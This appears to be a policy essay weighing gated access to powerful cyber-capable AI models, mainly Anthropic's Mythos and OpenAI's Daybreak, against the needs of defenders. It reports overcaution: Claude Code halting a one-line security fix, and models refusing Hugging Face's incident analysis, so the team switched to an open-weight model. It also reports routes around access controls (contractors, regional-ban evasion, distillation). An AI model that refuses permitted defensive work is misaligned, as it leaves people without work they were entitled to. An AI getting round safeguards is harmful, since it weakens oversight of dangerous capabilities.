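Companies know their models and can change access rules quickly, but they earn money from the people they admit. The dispute over Glasswing shows why officials might not want to let Anthropic alone decide who gets access. The administration had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, according to Herrera and Nolan. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request, a source close to Anthropic said. Intelligence agencies may know things about an applicant that no certificate or company register would show.

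Governments have their own conflicts of interest. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, which made it harder to tell whether the order was motivated by security or politics. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

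Drone regulators offer a more orderly example. They consult the public in the United States and give reasons for refusals in Europe. But the FAA has taken years over its rule for out-of-sight flights, while Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in about two months. Congress could instead set the grounds for blocking a model, a deadline and a right of appeal in law, and leave the technical thresholds to an agency that can update them. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

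US officials already help Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access. They may be better placed than Anthropic to confirm that a team has permission to test a power grid, but Anthropic does not say what they examine or whether they can veto an applicant. Under the published rules, a German electricity company that wanted this access to test its own grid would also need a review involving American officials.

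## Who is refused access, and what they use instead

The German electricity company could at least apply. Other defenders live where a programme does not operate, lack the right identity document, or are refused without explanation. Unlike a drone pilot who is refused permission to fly, most of them can lawfully switch to a substitute, such as a rival company's model, an older one or an open-weight one. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how good those substitutes are and whether attackers get more out of them than defenders do.

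### People the rules leave out

Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest tier, and OpenAI does the same with rare exceptions. A bug bounty hunter with ten years' experience can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, while a newly hired tester at an approved firm may get far more access. Operating as a company may not help the bounty hunter much, because Anthropic's route for small testing firms requires at least two certified testers. A one-person firm would need another qualification, such as a recent credit in its own name for finding a flaw.

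Others are refused because of where they live, which identity documents they hold or how old they are. OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. Anthropic does not accept student cards, employee badges, bank cards or temporary paper documents as proof of identity, so someone waiting for a new passport may also have to wait for access. OpenAI also refuses anyone under 18, whereas Canada allows people to fly drones alone from the age of 14.

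Certificates also cost money. The two that a small testing firm needs cost more than twice as much as the Canadian pilot's two upper certificates, including flight reviews.

Requiring a single credential can exclude most of a profession. The British government drafted a legal defence for security researchers who might otherwise break the Computer Misuse Act. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, the draft covered only scanning, and only by British nationals with a chartered title from the UK Cyber Security Council. That would protect about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals, or 0.4%. Anthropic accepts several kinds of evidence, so its rules should not exclude people on that scale.

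### What refused applicants describe

The clearest accounts of refusal come from OpenAI's user forum. People whose applications succeed have little reason to post there, so the complaints cannot show how common wrongful refusals are.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company writes that Anthropic approved them instantly but OpenAI refused them, although Persona had apparently accepted their identity documents. A colleague on the same team got through after several tries on different devices. The researcher suspected a software bug, perhaps because they had first applied as an organisation by mistake. OpenAI's support staff said the programme allowed no retries or appeals, though the current rules allow another attempt if the system offers one. A refusal is weak evidence that someone is dangerous when another company has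 approved the same person.

Some refusals also involve the technical error that removed people's access to Blue in August. One user lost access after being approved for more than a month. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), the user says that support admitted the fault and told them to reapply, and that the new check found them ineligible. Support called this a "definitive eligibility result". OpenAI may have been right the second time, but the user has no way to check.

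A third user had had access since April, but their work account could not use the login protection that OpenAI had begun to require. Support suggested opening a personal account, but the identity check on that account failed. In the same thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user reports asking OpenAI only to confirm that it had recorded Persona's result correctly. Instead of answering, support staff repeatedly said they could not override decisions or hear appeals.

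Safeguards also block people who don't see themselves as security professionals. Techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's account of asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product they were building. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer objected to the access programme because applying meant waiting days for approval, handing over a passport, giving up any exemption from data retention and possibly still being refused. These objections are partly overstated, since the target for a decision is two days and some organisations can keep their exemption. But Anthropic also says that nobody needs the programme for everyday secure development. The block was probably a false alarm, and better vetting would not have prevented it, because a product engineer has no reason to apply in advance.

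Small applicants do succeed. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a request about a computer worm that Claude blocked until Anthropic had reviewed the writer's application.

### Reasons and second chances

| | What a refused applicant learns | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Transport Canada exam | That she missed a published pass mark | Retake it after 24 hours, as often as she pays |
| European flight authorisation | The authority's reasons | Change the plan or the evidence and apply again |
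| Anthropic's program | The decision, to compare with a published list of evidence | Reapply after seven days |
| OpenAI's Daybreak, as an individual | That her identity failed or her account is ineligible | Try again if the system offers it |

Anthropic's page on identity checks also mentions staff looking at records to review an appeal, so a person whose document the system misread seems to have some recourse. OpenAI has a better reason than an aviation regulator to keep its fraud checks secret, because a fraudster could use an explanation to get past them, but that does not explain why support would not say whether anyone had looked for a bug. American drone operators have often been no better off, given the FAA's unclear guidance on waivers.

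### Subsidies

Cost is the easiest barrier for a company to remove. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for essential services, including water, electricity, banking, local government and non-profits. According to *OpenAI Pledges $1bn* (Coker, 2026), the scheme starts in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks. OpenAI would also run a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends threat warnings to thousands of American public bodies and helps them after attacks. An initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders would get Daybreak, guided training and hands-on help.

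The training may matter more than the money, because a small water company gains little from a powerful model if nobody there can check its findings. The pilot is meant to supply that competence, whereas Anthropic requires it in advance for its higher tiers.

There is little evidence yet of how many of those excluded this funding reaches. The September announcement promised spending and a first group, with expansion to follow once the partners had an approach they could repeat, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a count of organisations since. The money goes to organisations in chosen sectors, so it does not help freelance researchers, applicants in unsupported regions or people whose identity checks failed, all of whom could probably have afforded the subscription.

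### European authorities wait for Mythos

European institutions waited months for access to Mythos despite their money and legitimacy. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access in spring 2026. According to The Next Web, they had learned that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, and no European institution could see the findings.

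OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco to negotiate, and Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing.

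ENISA started testing Mythos 5 only in September, about three months after Anthropic agreed to give it access, and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The American export order, lifted at the end of June, probably explains only part of the wait. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

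One agency's access to the model does not extend to a Spanish hospital or a Polish bank. The European Commission has advised organisations to start with AI that is already available, including open-source models. Banks were also making their own arrangements. BNP Paribas expanded a partnership with a Paris AI company, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

### Who has turned to open-weight models

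The best-documented switch to another model happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI's test models broke into its network. The security team had 17,600 intrusion logs to analyse and asked Claude Opus and Fable to examine the attack commands and exploit code, but they mostly refused. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) quotes the engineers as writing, "Their safety guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one." The team moved the work to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

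The switch delayed the response even though Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) argues that most organisations could not have switched at all. Running a model privately means buying scarce processors, which can take months, and hiring specialists. A firm can instead rent the hardware, or keep a smaller unrestricted model as a fallback for refused requests. Cisco's researchers also suggest that an industry could share one model, though the companies would have to agree on rules and would all need the model at once during a crisis.

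Approval in advance might have helped Hugging Face, since both companies' lowest tiers permit incident response. A two-day review is too slow to help during a break-in.

Security vendors have begun to design products to work around refusals. In July, fifteen of them founded the Agentic SOC Alliance to promote products that can swap one model for another. When staff at ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, asked AI agents to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw, many models refused. Using several models can also improve detection. In tests by Palo Alto Networks, no model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A defender without access to one provider's best model may therefore miss flaws that no substitute finds, even one that is equally good on average.

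### How far behind the substitutes are

The gap in finding flaws and writing ordinary exploits was already small in tests of earlier models. The security company Forescout found that Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 were the two most capable models it tried, and that neither needed elaborate prompts. Half of the models it tested could write working exploits unaided, whereas 93% had failed at exploit development a year earlier.

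In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher describes finding previously unknown flaws in basic software with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The researcher attributes the results largely to the harness, the software that directs the model's work. If that is right, skilled people can make up for a weaker model with a better harness, and restricting access to a model slows them less than it slows beginners.

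By July, GLM-5.2 had scored 51.1% on the capability measure used by F5 Labs (2026), which does not test security skills. That was within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8. On F5's separate safety score, GLM-5.2 got 46.58 and Claude Sonnet 5 got 93.08. Grok 4.3, a closed model, got 16.25, so someone looking for a less guarded model may not need to download one.

None of these tests includes the restricted models of late 2026, which are more capable. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened imitation of a company network on their own, although the testers had not planted a way in (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The evidence suggests that open-weight models are close behind the restricted models at analysing code but considerably further behind at carrying out a whole attack on a defended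 network. The signatories of the June open letter estimate that open-weight models are months behind overall.

A model only months behind the leader can still be much less capable. In May the Institute estimated that models' autonomous cyber capability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model three months behind would have about 60% of the leader's capability, one six months behind about 40%, and one a year behind about 17%. This measure does not translate directly into damage, but at this pace a short delay can matter more than it would in a slower field.

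### Resold and false accounts

An attacker who wants the restricted model itself has to get into someone's account. Neither company appears to publish how many accounts were resold or opened under a false identity, so it is unknown how often approved users sell their access.

The security measures in both programmes work better against theft of an account than against its sale, because a seller cooperates with the buyer. The main deterrent to selling is that the owner is named and verified, so she risks losing her access and perhaps her reputation. A Blue account should be worth little to a criminal because it unlocks little attack work. A Red customer's access would be worth a great deal, but it belongs to a business, which has more to lose.

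The documented evasions took other forms. An outside group reached Mythos through a contractor, and biologists got around Anthropic's regional ban. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes Chinese efforts to copy American models on an industrial scale through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. This would help close the gap between restricted and open-weight models. Safeguards may slow the copying a little, since a refusal gives the copier nothing useful to train on.

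### Whether the delay is worth the cost

Cisco's researchers argue that refusals slow defenders down without hindering attackers. They cite state-backed hackers who, once banned from the leading companies' services, moved to unrestricted models on their own machines. This shows that a ban does not stop such groups, but it is weaker evidence that the ban did not hinder them. They had presumably chosen the banned models for a reason, and running their own takes the same scarce hardware and skill that defenders struggle to find. Axios reported that Cisco is among the companies OpenAI allows to build Daybreak's models into their products, so it is not arguing as an outsider.

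The effect of a gate is easier to see with the three groups side by side.

| | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved defenders | Newest model | Newest model, after vetting |
| Refused defenders | Newest model | Older, guarded or open-weight model |
| Attackers | Newest model | Older or open-weight model, or stolen access |

Refused defenders lose a tool, but so do their attackers. The loss is somewhat worse for defenders, because a law-abiding company may stick with a guarded commercial model and accept its refusals, while a criminal will pick whichever model complies. But approved defenders include the makers of browsers and operating systems, whose fixes benefit everyone who installs them. A small town's water company that would never have used Mythos well is probably better off if attackers cannot use it either.

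Companies also restrict each new model when they release it, so the delay recurs. This can keep attackers a few months behind for as long as companies keep releasing better models, which gives approved defenders a lasting advantage instead of only postponing the harm.

How much that advantage helps depends on repairs, and most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported in open-source software have not been fixed. If an open-weight model can find the same flaws six months later, many of them will probably still be there. In August, more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, warned of a "narrowing window" before AI attacks put public services at severe risk. According to The Next Web, Google had already confirmed in May the first known case of attackers using an exploit that an AI system had built for an unknown flaw it found.

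*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives a further reason to slow down beginners in particular. It argues that people who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually absorb a professional code along the way, which is why murderous doctors are so rare. AI gives people the ability without the years of learning or the code. On this view, keeping the strongest models from beginners for a few months has some value even if experts find substitutes at once. Forescout's results suggest that this protection is already weakening for simple exploits, which a beginner can now get from a model that anyone can download.

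The case for delay is therefore strongest for models that can carry out a whole intrusion, because the substitutes are furthest behind there. It is weakest for tasks such as reading malware or explaining an exploit that attackers have already used. Open-weight models do these tasks well enough that refusing to help with them wastes hours of defenders' time and hinders attackers very little. Both companies could loosen their standard safeguards for these tasks and still keep the restrictions on Red Team Access and Daybreak Red.
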